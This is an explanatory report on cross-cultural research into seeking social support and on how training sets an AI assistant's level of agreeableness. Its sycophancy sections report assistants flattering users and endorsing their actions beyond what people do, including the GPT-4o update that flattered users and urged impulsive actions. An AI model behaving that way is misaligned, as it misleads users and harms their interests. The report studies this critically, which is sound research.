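# Cultural differences in how people seek support, and how agreeable an AI assistant should be

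## Support, validation and challenge: the basic ideas

Social support is the comfort, advice and practical help that people get from others when life is hard. Many studies link it to lower distress, quicker recovery from illness and a lower risk of dying from serious disease. Across cultures, people differ in whether they tell anyone about a problem, what downsides telling has for them, and which replies help them.

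People used to have conversations like these with family, friends or a professional. They now have many of them with AI assistants, programs such as ChatGPT that run on large language models (LLMs) and answer in ordinary language. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which nearly a quarter of US adults used LLMs for mental health support. Developers largely fix an assistant's manner in advance for users from every culture, including how readily it agrees with people or contradicts them.

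Suppose a user tells an assistant that she turned down a job her father had found her at his friend's firm. They quarrelled, and he has not spoken to her for three days. She writes that he never listens and that she means to move out at the weekend. The assistant could reply in several ways, none of them obviously wrong. It could comfort her by saying that three days of silence from a parent would hurt almost anyone. It could offer advice, such as sending him a short message tonight and looking at rents before Saturday. Or it could disagree with her, saying that "never listens" may be unfair because her father perhaps risked his standing with his friend to get her the job, and that leaving this week could make the quarrel harder to mend.

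### Kinds of support

Conflicts with parents, like this one, were among the recent social stressors that students described in *Culture and Social Support* (Taylor, Sherman and colleagues, 2004). The paper distinguishes informational support, which helps a person understand a stressful event and work out how to cope with it, from instrumental (practical) support, which is tangible aid such as money, goods or a service. Emotional support is warmth and reassurance that the person is valued. An assistant can supply any amount of information and warm words, but its practical help is more limited. It can draft the message to the father or search for rooms, but it can't provide a place to stay.

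Comfort is emotion-focused support because it addresses how the user feels, while advice and practical aid are problem-focused. Support is also called solicited if it follows a request and unsolicited if it doesn't. The daughter's message is hard to classify because it contains no question, so she may want a plan or may only want someone to know.

The daughter has at least told someone about her father. Kim, Sherman and Taylor (2008), in a review also titled *Culture and Social Support*, call this explicit support, in which a person turns to others over a specific stressful event and gets advice, practical aid or emotional comfort from them. Implicit support is the comfort a person gets from close relationships without discussing the problem. The daughter might have spent the evening watching television at a cousin's flat, said nothing about her father, and gone home feeling better. Or she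 might just have thought about people she is close to. Psychologists also use the term perceived support, which includes the belief that one could ask others for help if needed. Implicit support differs in its emphasis on not disclosing the problem.

### Validation, endorsement and challenge

In psychotherapy, validation means communicating to a person that their responses make sense and are understandable in their situation. Kuo, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2022) take this definition from the psychologist Marsha Linehan in *The who and what of validation*, and show that a validating message can contain very little. In their study, 126 students listened to recorded stories of rejection, including one in which a mother is disappointed by low exam marks. Each student rated a list of emotions. The computer then named the emotion the student had rated strongest and added either that 90% of others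 had reported similarly or, in the invalidating condition, that only 10% had. Neither message included a judgment of whether the mother had been fair.

Endorsement is agreement with what the user believes or does, as in "you are right, he never listens", whereas "It makes sense that you feel hurt" only validates. Researchers on dialogue systems do not all distinguish the two. The coding guide in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) focuses on feelings and experience, with sample phrases such as "That's hard". The definition of validation in *I Understand How You Feel* (2026) also includes recognising and acknowledging thoughts and actions, which makes it difficult to distinguish acknowledging the daughter's decision to leave from approving of it.

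Chi and colleagues provide some evidence that a reply can validate someone's feelings without endorsing their version of events, at least when a machine writes it. The two can be hard to separate because feelings rest on interpretations, and telling someone that her anger is understandable already leans a little towards her account. The study collected about 9,000 replies from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to some 3,000 Reddit posts by people who were venting or seeking advice, and had two other LLMs score each reply on nine behaviours. The scores fell into three clusters, labelled Soothe (which includes validation), Reframe (which includes offering another interpretation and gentle moral pushback) and Endorse. Soothing was almost uncorrelated with endorsement (0.04) and moderately correlated with reframing (0.31), so in these replies comfort was more closely associated with challenge than with agreement.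 The correlations describe one model under three sets of instructions, and human friends may well combine these behaviours differently.

Readers are worse at separating them. A majority vote of lay raters caught only 60% of the endorsements that both clinically trained raters had identified. This matters because ordinary people's ratings play a large part in how assistants learn to reply.

Challenge is a reply that questions, corrects or disagrees with what the user believes, did or plans. It ranges from a clarifying question ("has he said why the job mattered to him?") to flat contradiction. It is compatible with validation, since an assistant can acknowledge that the silence hurts and still doubt that the father never listens.

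### Sycophancy

An assistant is sycophantic when it agrees with or flatters users beyond what the facts or their interests warrant. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) defines sycophancy as inappropriate agreement. In its method, an LLM judge first labels the user's claim as valid, invalid, contested, unverifiable and so on, then rates the reply on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation (meaning agreement with the claim, which this report calls endorsement). The judge flags the reply only if it fails to challenge a claim that warranted correction. On this account, "you were right to refuse the job" can be sycophantic or fair, depending on whether the user's claim warranted correction.

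The judge would struggle to label the daughter's message, since nobody outside the family knows whether her father listens. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) offers a definition meant to cover such cases. It takes the notion of face from the sociologist Erving Goffman, meaning the self-image a person wants to keep up in an interaction, and defines social sycophancy as the excessive preservation of the user's face. An assistant can preserve face by affirming the user, through emotional validation or moral endorsement. It can also avoid imposing on the user, by hedging, making suggestions that leave the situation as it is, or accepting the user's framing of the problem. In one of the paper's examples, a user found no bins in a park and left bags of rubbish on a tree branch. GPT-4o praised the user's intention to clean up, while a human commenter pointed out that the park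 expects visitors to take their rubbish home.

Judging what is "excessive" requires a standard of comparison. Cheng and colleagues use the replies that people wrote to the same questions, although they don't treat those replies as ground truth. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) later made a similar comparison and found that, across 11 models, assistants affirmed users' actions 50% more than people did, which suggests that they do exceed the human baseline. But that baseline depends on which people wrote the replies. Cheng and colleagues count hedging towards social sycophancy, yet in some families and workplaces it is surely just how a considerate person gives advice, so an assistant that seems servile in one community could seem normal in another.

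In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) had 877 people in three samples read conversations with chatbots and rate them. The sycophancy ratings separated into uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement, and people who saw more sycophancy in a chatbot also tended to see more empathy. The choice of chatbots may partly explain this link. Most of the studies instructed the sycophantic chatbots to be agreeable and flattering and the comparison chatbots to challenge the user, so readers in those studies never saw a chatbot designed to be both warm and critical.

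### Two views of the self, and a puzzle

*Culture and the Self* (Markus and Kitayama, 1991), the starting point for most research on culture and support, describes two ways of understanding what a person is. On the independent view, common in the United States and Western Europe, a person is a separate individual who acts on inner thoughts, feelings and preferences and ought to discover and express them. On the interdependent view, which the paper associates with Japan and other Asian cultures and also with African, Latin American and many southern European ones, a person is part of a web of relationships and acts largely on what the others in it appear to think, feel and expect. In the paper's example, an American parent coaxing a child to eat says to think of the starving children in Ethiopia and be grateful to be different from them, while a Japanese parent says to think of the farmer,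 who will feel bad if the rice goes to waste. Similarly, refusing a job can be seen as a decision about one's own life or as an event between a father, his friend and his daughter.

Taylor and colleagues found that interdependent people share their troubles less, although they might be expected to share more because they see themselves as connected to others. When students in California and Seoul were asked what they did to relieve stress, 57% of the European Americans mentioned other people, compared with 39% of the Koreans. This comparison is rough, because the category included simply being with friends or family and so mixed implicit support with explicit. Two further studies in the United States used questionnaire items about seeking comfort, advice and help, and Asian and Asian American students again reported relying on others less than European Americans did.

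This evidence is narrow, as is much of the later research. Most of it compares East Asians, or Americans of East Asian descent, with European Americans, and many participants were university students. Kim and colleagues note that the vast majority of studies showing the benefits of seeking support come from the United States, and they call for similar work on Latin American and Middle Eastern cultures. The theory of the self behind the research is also in dispute. Matsumoto (1999), in *Culture and self*, concluded that the evidence severely challenged it. Vignoles, Owe and colleagues (2016), in *Beyond the 'East–West' Dichotomy*, tested it on 7,279 adults in 33 nations and found that some of its predictions held, but that a single contrast between independence and interdependence was too simple. They needed seven dimensions instead of one, and found that cultural groups emphasized different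 ways of being both independent and interdependent.

"Culture" in these studies means the average of a group. Markus and Kitayama warn that individuals vary within every culture, and that their description of Americans may fit white middle-class men best. In the comparison of California and Seoul, 43% of the European Americans did not mention other people, and 39% of the Koreans did mention them. An assistant that knew where the daughter comes from would still know rather little about what she wants to hear.

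### How training sets the level of agreeableness

An assistant's readiness to agree comes largely from its training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the procedure. Developers take a model that has already learned from a large amount of text and fine-tune it on examples of good answers. Then they give it prompts, rate its answers, and adjust it so that highly rated answers become more likely and poorly rated ones less so. The ratings combine several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The developers decide how much each signal counts.

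Human judgement often enters an assistant's training through comparisons, in which raters see two answers to the same message and choose the better one. Developers use many such choices to fit a reward model, a program that gives every answer a score. A wide gap between two scores predicts that most raters would choose the higher-scoring answer. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses how training on these scores changes the assistant's answers (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback). In the idealised case, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and β measures how strongly training favours high scores, then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one.

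Suppose that before this stage the model endorses the daughter's plan in half of its answers and gently questions it in the other half, and that 60% of raters prefer the endorsement. If scores are fitted in the usual way, training moves the odds of endorsement from even to 1.5^β to 1. With β = 1, the model endorses her plan 60% of the time. With β = 4, it does so about 84% of the time, even though the raters' preference is no stronger. If 60% of raters had preferred the question instead, training with β = 4 would have reduced endorsement to about 16%.

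Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three collections of human choices and found that raters lean towards agreement less than is usually assumed. For each collection, they took the share of comparisons in which raters preferred the more agreeable answer and subtracted the share in which raters preferred the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in a dataset from the company Anthropic, 8.6 in votes from the public site Chatbot Arena, and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, whose raters came from five countries. The difference was often largest where agreement was appropriate. However, on moral and interpersonal claims that the judge had labelled invalid, Chatbot Arena raters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one. The collections also differ in their instructions and their mix of questions,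 so nationality may not be the explanation. Still, developers who train on different collections will get different assistants.

An update to GPT-4o in April 2025 showed how sensitive an assistant's agreeableness can be to changes in training. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI also sets some of its models' style explicitly in its Model Spec, a published description of how they should behave. An earlier edition gave the default style as "warm, empathetic, and helpful", according to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*. OpenAI acknowledged in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that with 500 million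 weekly users "a single default can't capture every preference".

Developers therefore choose a level of agreeableness whether or not they mean to. To choose well, they need to know how people differ in whether they ask for support, how asking affects them and which replies help. They also need to know how much these differences depend on conditions such as relational mobility, the freedom a society gives people to form new relationships and leave old ones, and whether the differences persist when the listener is a machine, which has no place in the family and no friendship with the father's friend to protect. Finally, they have to decide whether to aim for the same level of validation and challenge for every user in a given kind of situation, or to pursue what researchers call pluralistic alignment and design assistants to serve people whose values and preferences differ.

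## Why some people hold back from asking for help

The daughter who quarrelled with her father could ring her cousin, but she will probably imagine the call first. Her cousin would worry, and might feel obliged to take her side or think less of her for turning down a job her father had made an effort to find. Her cousin would also offer comfort, and perhaps a place to stay for the weekend. If the trouble she foresees outweighs the help, the daughter won't ring, and her cousin won't know that anything was wrong.

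Psychologists call this worry relational concern, the fear that asking for help will burden others, disturb harmony or lower one's standing. It arises after the stressful event, when the person thinks of telling someone, and it can stop them from doing so. The daughter's decision also depends on how much good she expects the help to do and whether she thinks her cousin would want to give it. Researchers have used all these expectations to explain why people of East Asian background report asking for support less than European Americans do.

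### Which concerns account for the gap

Taylor and colleagues compared only 56 European American students in California with 55 Korean students in Seoul, and the difference in how many mentioned other people was barely statistically significant. Both groups listed a similar number of strategies, so the difference wasn't simply due to the Koreans writing less. More Koreans mentioned drinking or smoking (25% against 9%), but in both countries students who mentioned these were also more likely to mention other people, which suggests that they were drinking with others.

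In that comparison, each student could have been thinking of a different kind of stress. In a second study, 72 students in California, 26 of them European American and 46 of Asian background, described their worst recent social and academic stressors. They then rated, from 1 to 5, how much they had used various ways of coping. The European Americans averaged 3.47 for seeking support, and those of Asian background averaged 3.02. The gap was clearest for emotional support (3.63 against 3.08). It was smaller for advice and practical help, where it could have been due to chance.

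Immigrants in this sample reported less help from their families than US-born Asian Americans did (1.95 versus 2.98 on a seven-point scale). Norms against asking may weaken as families spend longer in the United States, but Taylor and colleagues also point out that the parents of US-born students may be better able to help. Their third study found a similar trend in support seeking, with averages of 3.28 for immigrants, 3.52 for US-born Asian Americans and 3.87 for European Americans, although the difference between the two Asian groups was not statistically significant.

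The researchers told two discussion groups about these results and asked why people might hold back. Knowing the results may have encouraged students to offer whatever sounded right. They said that telling others could disturb the group, make the problem worse by alarming people, invite criticism or make the speaker lose face, and that people have a duty to deal with their own problems. The researchers wrote 38 questionnaire items about these five reasons and gave them to 157 other students, who had just reported how they coped with a recent social stressor. Students of Asian background rated every reason higher than the comparison group did, but both rated the duty to deal with one's own problems highest.

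Taylor and colleagues then used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the link between Asian background and less support seeking was explained by relational concern. On a scale where 0 means no relationship, Asian background was associated with less support seeking (−0.18) and more relational concern (0.32), and relational concern was associated with less support seeking (−0.45). Multiplying the last two figures gives the part of the gap in support seeking explained by relational concern, about −0.14, or roughly four fifths of the total. The remaining −0.04 was indistinguishable from zero. A second factor, which the researchers interpreted as a wish to solve problems independently, explained none of the gap.

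By the same figures, cultural background accounts for only about 3% of the variation in support seeking among these students, while relational concern accounts for about a fifth. How a student expects others to react is therefore a much better predictor of whether she will ask for help than where her family came from.

The figures are consistent with relational concern causing people not to ask for help, but they also fit other explanations. Students who seldom ask may give respectable reasons when a researcher asks why, and shyness or one bad experience could both cause the worry and keep them from asking. Some items also mix the reason with the behaviour. A student who agrees that "I would rather keep my problems to myself than risk criticism" is reporting that she doesn't ask as well as why. The label "relational" also fits the factor a little loosely, because the factor correlated strongly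 with all five reasons, including self-reliance.

### Whose goals are in mind

A stronger test is to change what people are thinking about and see whether their willingness to ask for help changes too. Kim, Sherman and colleagues (2006), in *Pursuit of Comfort and Pursuit of Harmony*, did this with 379 students in California, 102 of them Asian American. They used priming, a short task that brings a subject to mind before the main questions. Some students wrote down their own five most important goals, some wrote those of a group they felt close to, and some wrote those of a group they did not feel close to. A control group wrote nothing. Everyone then described their greatest current social stressor, rated how much they would turn to others, and said how successfully they expected to resolve it.

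European Americans gave much the same answers whatever they had written. The Asian Americans' averages varied:

| Whose goals they wrote about | Willingness to seek support (1–5) | Expected success in resolving the problem (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's (control) | 3.18 | 4.77 |
| A close group's | 3.56 | 4.30 |
| A distant group's | 3.99 | 5.16 |
| Their own | 4.05 | 5.13 |

Asian Americans were more willing to ask for help after thinking about themselves or a distant group than in the control condition. Their willingness in both cases also exceeded the 3.64 that European Americans averaged in the control condition. Thinking about a close group did not lower willingness below the control level, and Kim and colleagues had predicted that these two conditions would look alike. They argue that Asian Americans already have their close relationships in mind when they consider asking, so a reminder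 adds little, while thinking about something else makes asking easier. This explanation is plausible, but each condition had only about 25 Asian Americans, and the study measured only what they said they would do.

A further experiment repeated the procedure with 152 students, who this time named the stressor before the priming task so that the task could not influence which problem they chose. The researchers combined 68 Asian Americans with 13 Latino Americans, too few to show much about Latino cultures. These students were again more willing to seek help when they wrote about their own goals (3.97, against 3.23 in the control condition). The close-group condition fell in between, at 3.55, and did not differ reliably from either.

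Kim and colleagues also used this experiment to test whether people don't ask because they expect others to notice and help unasked. Asian and Latino Americans expected this more than European Americans, but the expectation was unrelated to how much support students said they would seek (a correlation of −0.03). Students with more relational concern tended to say they would seek less support (−0.37).

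The priming also changed how useful help seemed. Asian and Latino Americans rated the expected helpfulness of family and friends at 5.02 out of 7 after writing about their own goals, but at 4.28 after writing about a close group's goals and 4.07 in the control condition. Their relatives had not changed, so presumably the students were weighing the help against the trouble that asking for it might cause. A cousin's comfort helps a student less if she then feels guilty for worrying him. Relatives may also feel obliged to help, and a person who knows this may hesitate to pressure them. But relational concern correlated only modestly with expected helpfulness (−0.21), so it can't be the whole explanation.

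In an earlier study in the same paper, 73 students answered questions about a recent health problem. Asian Americans who had sought more emotional support reported less success in resolving the problem, while European Americans showed no such link. People with stubborn problems may well ask for more help, so this doesn't prove that asking made things worse. A 2007 laboratory experiment that measured stress hormones provides better evidence that asking can itself be stressful.

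All of these results come from what students said about themselves. The 2008 review by Kim, Sherman and Taylor describes a study that recorded what people did. Student couples came to a laboratory, where a hidden camera filmed them while one partner prepared a speech and the other worked on an easy or difficult puzzle. Asian American speakers asked for more help or consolation when their partner's puzzle was easy than when it was difficult. European Americans asked equally often in both cases. The Asian Americans therefore asked less when a request would have burdened their partner more, but they were not reluctant in general.

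People's fear of losing standing may also be realistic. In another study from the review, students watched a video of a young woman who had just had a stressful experience. European Americans thought better of her when she asked for support than when she only contacted someone. Asian Americans, especially those born in Asia, thought less of her when she asked. Students who judged her more harshly also tended to seek less support themselves. Someone whose friends share that judgement has good reason to be careful, particularly where relational mobility is low and friends are hard to replace.

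### Expecting others to care

Zheng, Masuda and colleagues (2021), in *Cultural differences in social support seeking*, proposed empathic concern, the tendency to feel sympathy for people in distress, as another mechanism. It usually comes up as a reason for giving help, but it may also affect asking for it, because people who readily feel for others tend to believe that people should help those in need.

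The researchers first surveyed 401 Japanese and 370 European Canadian students. The gap in support seeking was very small, at 0.15 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people within a group differ). In a random pair of students, one from each country, the Canadian would report more support seeking only about 54% of the time. The gap in empathic concern was much larger, at 0.57 standard deviations, and statistically it accounted for the whole difference in support seeking.

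A second survey covered adults rather than students, with 495 Japanese and 461 European American participants whose average age was about 40. The European Americans reported seeking more support, by 0.44 standard deviations, so a randomly chosen American would report more than a randomly chosen Japanese person about 62% of the time. The Japanese adults also reported less empathic concern and more relational concern. After the researchers adjusted for age, gender, social status and feelings about the stressor, the gap in support seeking was 0.37 points on the five-point scale. Empathic concern accounted for 0.12 points and relational concern for 0.05, which leaves more than half the gap unexplained.

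Relational concern thus accounted for about an eighth of the gap here, compared with four fifths among Taylor and colleagues' students. The two studies compared different populations and used different measures. The later questionnaire left out the items on self-reliance, which may have contributed to the earlier result.

Zheng's doctoral thesis, *Social Support Seeking*, examined how empathic concern might lead people to ask for help. The proposed link is projection: people assume others are like themselves, so those who want to help expect others to want to help them. Zheng had 847 Japanese and European American adults imagine making small requests, such as borrowing a stranger's phone or getting help with a pushchair on the stairs. The Americans expected 58% of people to agree, and the Japanese expected 47%. People with more empathic concern had more faith in others' willingness to help,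 and they sought more support. But the full chain, in which culture affects empathic concern, which affects this faith, which affects support seeking, accounted for only 0.03 of the 0.52-point gap between the two groups.

The claim that Japanese people feel less sympathy than North Americans needs particular caution. People rate themselves by comparison with those around them, so a kind person with kind neighbours may give themselves an average score. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and add that Westerners may describe themselves more flatteringly. They also cite a comparison of 63 countries in which more collectivist countries scored higher on empathic concern. Correlations within each country are less affected by this problem, because they compare people with their own compatriots. In both Japan and the United States, people with more empathic concern sought more support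 (correlations of 0.23 and 0.24). Empathic concern may therefore explain who asks for help within a country better than it explains differences between countries.

Holding back is not common to all of Asia either. Kim, Sherman and Taylor found it in every Asian subgroup they examined, but few of their participants were of Indian background. In interviews by Miller, Akiyama and Kapadia (2017), which Zheng and colleagues describe, Indians were more positive about asking for help than Japanese or North Americans were. They were also less likely to see help as an exchange in which a favour creates a debt. Interdependence might therefore make asking harder mainly where people keep track of what they owe one another.

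### Distress told through the body

People can also let others know that they are suffering without focusing only on their feelings. The daughter might tell her cousin that she has had a headache for three days and can't eat. Researchers call this somatization, the expression of distress through bodily symptoms. A widely known Korean form is *hwa-byung*, or "anger illness", whose symptoms include headaches, shortness of breath and a lump in the throat.

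In *The Effectiveness of Somatization in Communicating Distress*, Choi, Chentsova-Dutton and Parrott (2016) asked 113 Korean students and 119 young Americans to write about a recent conflict as if they were telling a friend or a therapist. Words for the body and its states made up 1.29% of the Koreans' text and 0.87% of the Americans'. The Koreans also used more negative emotion words (3.61% against 2.86%), so bodily complaints did not replace talk of feelings. The two languages required different word-counting dictionaries, which makes it hard to tell whether the differences came from culture or language.

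In a second study, 84 Koreans and 79 European Americans read accounts of a failed job search and a conflict with a colleague. Some accounts ended with sadness and depression, others with physical symptoms such as headaches and dizziness. Koreans felt more sympathy when the account included physical symptoms (3.56 against 3.09 on a six-point scale). Americans felt about equally sympathetic either way, but found it easier to relate to the writer when the account described only feelings. Mentioning physical symptoms may therefore be a sensible way for a Korean speaker to gain a listener's sympathy. Overall, the Koreans expressed less sympathy than the Americans, but the writers were strangers, and Choi and colleagues suggest that sympathy in Korea may depend more on an existing relationship. If so, a general questionnaire about "people" in trouble could understate the sympathy Koreans feel for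 friends and family.

Choi and colleagues also measured relational concern, using much the same questionnaire as Zheng and colleagues, and found no reliable difference between Koreans (2.70) and Americans (2.87). But Koreans with more relational concern thought their written account had gone less well and would receive less empathy, whereas among Americans the concern made no difference. Culture may therefore affect how strongly this concern affects people, as well as how many people have it. In Zheng and colleagues' study, however, relational concern was more weakly tied to support seeking in Japan (−0.11) than in the United States (−0.21). The two studies measured different outcomes. Choi and colleagues told everyone to write and measured how they felt about disclosing, while Zheng and colleagues asked how often people sought support.

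## What open and unspoken support do to stress

People could overcome their reluctance to ask for help more easily if asking reliably made them feel better. For *Cultural Differences in the Impact of Social Support* (2007), Taylor, Welch and colleagues had students ask for help just before a stressful task, and measured how the students felt and how much cortisol, a stress hormone, was in their saliva.

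### Three writing tasks and a speech

The 81 undergraduates were 41 Asians and Asian Americans and 40 European Americans. Each gave a saliva sample and rated how upset and concerned they felt. They then learned that they would take the Trier Social Stress Test, a standard laboratory procedure that combines mental arithmetic with a speech. They had three minutes to prepare the speech, on why they would make a good administrative assistant in the psychology department.

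The researchers then randomly assigned the students to one of three writing tasks. In the explicit-support condition, students wrote a letter to someone close to them, asking for advice and support with the tasks ahead. In the implicit-support condition, they wrote about a group they felt close to and what was important to them about it. The control group described places they would recommend for a campus tour.

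Everyone then counted backwards aloud from 2,083 in steps of 13 for five minutes, while an experimenter urged them to go faster, and gave the speech for another five. They provided a second saliva sample 25 minutes after the arithmetic began, and rated how agitated, upset, stressed out and nervous they felt. The average changes were:

| Writing task | Distress, Asian and Asian American | Distress, European American | Cortisol, Asian and Asian American | Cortisol, European American |
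|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter asking for help (explicit) | 0.63 | −0.44 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| Text about a valued group (implicit) | −0.28 | 0.12 | −0.13 | 0.40 |
| Campus tour (control) | −0.19 | 0.16 | −0.17 | −0.05 |

The distress scores are relative. The researchers rescaled the ratings from before and after the test so that the whole sample averaged zero each time, then subtracted the earlier rating from the later one. A score of 0.63 means a group's distress rose by 0.63 standard deviations compared with the other students', and a negative score doesn't mean the test left anyone calmer. The cortisol figures are changes on a logarithmic scale, where zero means no change.

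Students of Asian background who wrote the letter became more distressed than those who wrote about a group. Cortisol rose in the letter writers and fell slightly in those who wrote about a group. European Americans reported the least distress after writing the letter, and their cortisol rose most after they wrote about a group. The effect of the writing task therefore depended on cultural background, which statisticians call an interaction. If background made no difference to the task's effect, an interaction this large would occur by chance about 3% of the time (p = .03 for both distress and cortisol). Heart rate and blood pressure showed no reliable effects.

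### Harm from one form, or benefit from the other?

Taylor and colleagues concluded that Asians and Asian Americans benefit more from implicit support than from explicit support, and that the reverse is true of European Americans. The averages support a narrower claim, because neither group clearly gained from the form of support that was supposed to suit it. Among students of Asian background, writing about a valued group (implicit support) worked no better than describing the campus, either for distress (p = .84) or for cortisol (p = .98). Among European Americans, none of the differences in distress was statistically significant, and cortisol was, if anything, higher after writing the letter (explicit support) than after describing the campus.

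There is more evidence that the form of support that didn't match students' culture did harm. Compared with the campus tour, the letter raised cortisol among students of Asian background (p = .05), and writing about a group raised it among European Americans (p = .03).

Even this evidence is fragile, because each of the six groups contained only about 13 people. Among students of Asian background, distress was 0.91 standard deviations higher after the letter than after writing about a group (p = .05). The 95% confidence interval runs from about zero to 1.8, so the true difference could be negligible or very large. The same comparison for cortisol fell just short of significance (p = .06). The researchers ran twelve tests to compare the three tasks with one another in both cultural groups and on both measures. Three reached the .05 level, but the researchers did not correct for multiple testing.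 A simple correction would require p-values below about .004, and none of the twelve was that low. The two interactions are better evidence because each tests the whole pattern at once, but with p = .03 in such a small sample, they still need to be replicated.

The control group makes the results harder to interpret. The Trier test normally raises cortisol substantially, yet students who had described the campus hardly reacted to it. Taylor and colleagues suggest that the campus tour distracted them or reminded them of a place they valued. If so, the control task was soothing, and writing about a group may have helped students of Asian background after all. The letter may also look harmful partly because it kept students thinking about the upcoming test. But distraction can't easily explain why the letter affected the two cultural groups differently, since both had to think about the test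 as they wrote.

Writing about a group is also a weak imitation of implicit support. If the daughter spends an evening at her cousin's flat without mentioning her father, she has company, a meal and something else to think about. The students had only a few minutes alone with their thoughts, and the instructions did not present the group as a source of support. In a similar exercise by Kim and colleagues in 2006, Asian Americans expected less from family and friends after writing about a close group's goals than after writing about their own. Thinking about close relationships may therefore bring obligations to mind as well as comfort.

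Most importantly, nobody answered the letters. The students went straight from writing to the stress test, so the experiment measured the effect of writing a request, not of any help it might bring. Someone who writes to a cousin for help could feel worse while writing but better after the cousin replies. The researchers also did not measure relational concern, so it remains only a plausible explanation of why the letter was stressful. For an AI assistant, the experiment is relevant to the moment when a user types out a problem, but it doesn't show how warm or critical the reply should be.

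### Later experiments

No exact replication with all three writing tasks seems to have appeared. The closest is Vu's (2019) master's thesis, *The Effects of Culture and Gender Roles*. Vu put 95 students at San José State University through the same kind of stress test. Beforehand, some wrote to a parent asking for advice, others wrote to a friend, and a control group wrote about their own concerns over the test. Vu chose this control task because the campus tour in the original experiment might have distracted students.

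This time the effect of the writing task on cortisol did not depend reliably on cultural background (p = .26). Across both kinds of letter, Vu found that cortisol rose by 0.23 micrograms per decilitre among students of Asian background and by 0.14 among European Americans. The difference was in the predicted direction but could easily have been due to chance (p = .17).

One would expect these results if the campus tour had made the letter look worse than it was. They don't settle the question, because Vu's groups were almost as small as the original ones, with 13 to 18 students each. Vu also excluded 38 people who had not completed their questionnaires, and the study had no implicit-support condition. It could easily have missed a real effect, but it weakens the case that asking for help is in itself stressful for people of Asian background.

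Other experiments suggest that the circumstances of a request matter. Wang and Lau (2015), in *Mutual and Non-Mutual Social Support*, compared support that goes both ways with support that goes only one way. According to Vu's summary, Asian Americans had lower cortisol and reported less stress when the support was mutual, while European Americans responded similarly to both kinds. A person who has helped her cousin may worry less about imposing on him. Mojaverian and Kim (2013), in *Interpreting a Helping Hand*, also found that Asian Americans reported better outcomes from unsolicited than from solicited support. Both results fit the idea that relational concern makes asking stressful, and that help is easier to accept when it doesn't feel like an imposition.

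Guan (2015), in *Social Support across Source and Context*, tested support that people actually received. In the study, 103 young women, 59 from Asian backgrounds, faced a stressful laboratory task. Beforehand, a friend supported some of them in person and others through instant messages, while the rest received no support. Among women from non-Asian backgrounds, those supported in person produced less cortisol than the others. Among Asian Americans, cortisol did not differ significantly between the three conditions.

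A friend's support therefore had no detectable effect on the Asian Americans' cortisol, whereas distress and raised cortisol followed the unanswered letter in 2007. The contrast is only suggestive, because Guan's comparison group combined European Americans with African Americans, Latinas and women of mixed heritage.

### Asking for help in everyday life

Laboratory tests last about an hour and involve a problem that participants would not have chosen to discuss. In their 2008 review, Kim, Sherman and Taylor describe a diary study of ordinary stress among Korean and European American students. Every day for a week, the students reported their most stressful event, how many people they had communicated with afterwards, and how many they had told about it. The European Americans used explicit support more, while a larger share of the Koreans' contact with others was about something else.

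Among the European Americans, only the number of people they told predicted how satisfied they were with life that day. Among the Koreans, both kinds of contact predicted greater satisfaction. Telling people was also associated with more regret and shame for the Koreans, but not for the European Americans. Open support thus seems to have been a mixed experience for the Koreans, who may have felt bad about troubling a friend but still been glad they talked.

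In *Cultural differences in stress and affection following social support receipt*, Pourmand, Lawley and Lehman (2021) looked at what happens after people receive help. They asked students in Singapore and the United States to divide each of two days into episodes, such as a class or a meal, and to rate their emotions in each. The students also noted when someone had supported them, and 163 reported at least one occasion.

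Singaporean students' stress in the next episode was 0.24 points higher on a seven-point scale if they had just received support. American students' stress was 0.15 points lower, but that decrease could have been due to chance. Singaporean students also felt less affection after receiving support. Yet they were not avoiding support, since they reported it in more episodes than the American students did (an average of 4.9 versus 3.1).

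The researchers accounted for how stressed students had felt in the previous episode, which makes it less likely that the Singaporeans were simply having bad days. But a friend can help with a difficult problem in the afternoon, and the problem can still cause stress in the evening. If the Singaporean students tended to receive help with harder or longer-lasting problems, the same pattern would appear even if the help did them good.

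### Comfort with asking and general well-being

Lua, Majeed and colleagues (2022), in *Help-Seeking Tendencies and Subjective Well-Being*, studied a much larger sample of older people, with 4,041 American adults and 1,027 from Tokyo, averaging in their mid-fifties in both countries. Participants rated how true it was of them that asking for help came naturally, and that they preferred not to ask unless necessary. The researchers reversed the second rating and combined the two into a four-point measure of comfort with asking. They then related this measure to life satisfaction and to how often people had felt positive and negative emotions in the past 30 days.

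On a life satisfaction scale from 0 to 10, each extra point of comfort with asking went with a score 0.20 points higher among the Americans and 0.14 points lower among the Japanese. Adjusting for age, sex, marital status, social and economic position, and personality shrank the American figure to 0.05, which was no longer statistically significant, but left the Japanese figure at about −0.12.

Positive emotions showed a similar contrast. After the same adjustments, each extra point of comfort with asking for support was associated with 0.05 points more positive emotion on a five-point scale in the United States and 0.07 points less in Japan. Americans who were more comfortable asking also reported slightly fewer negative emotions, but there was no reliable link among the Japanese.

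These effects are small. Even without the adjustments, a Tokyo resident with the highest possible comfort score would be about 0.4 points less satisfied with life than one with the lowest. Comfort with asking accounts for less than 1% of the variation in life satisfaction among the Japanese participants.

The direction of cause is also unclear. Unhappiness may make people readier to ask for help, as Lua and colleagues acknowledge, and a survey taken at one time can't distinguish this from harm caused by asking. The questions were about attitudes, so the survey did not measure how often people asked for help or what happened when they did. The two items also had a reliability of only 0.44 in Japan, which is poor on a measure that normally runs from 0 to 1.

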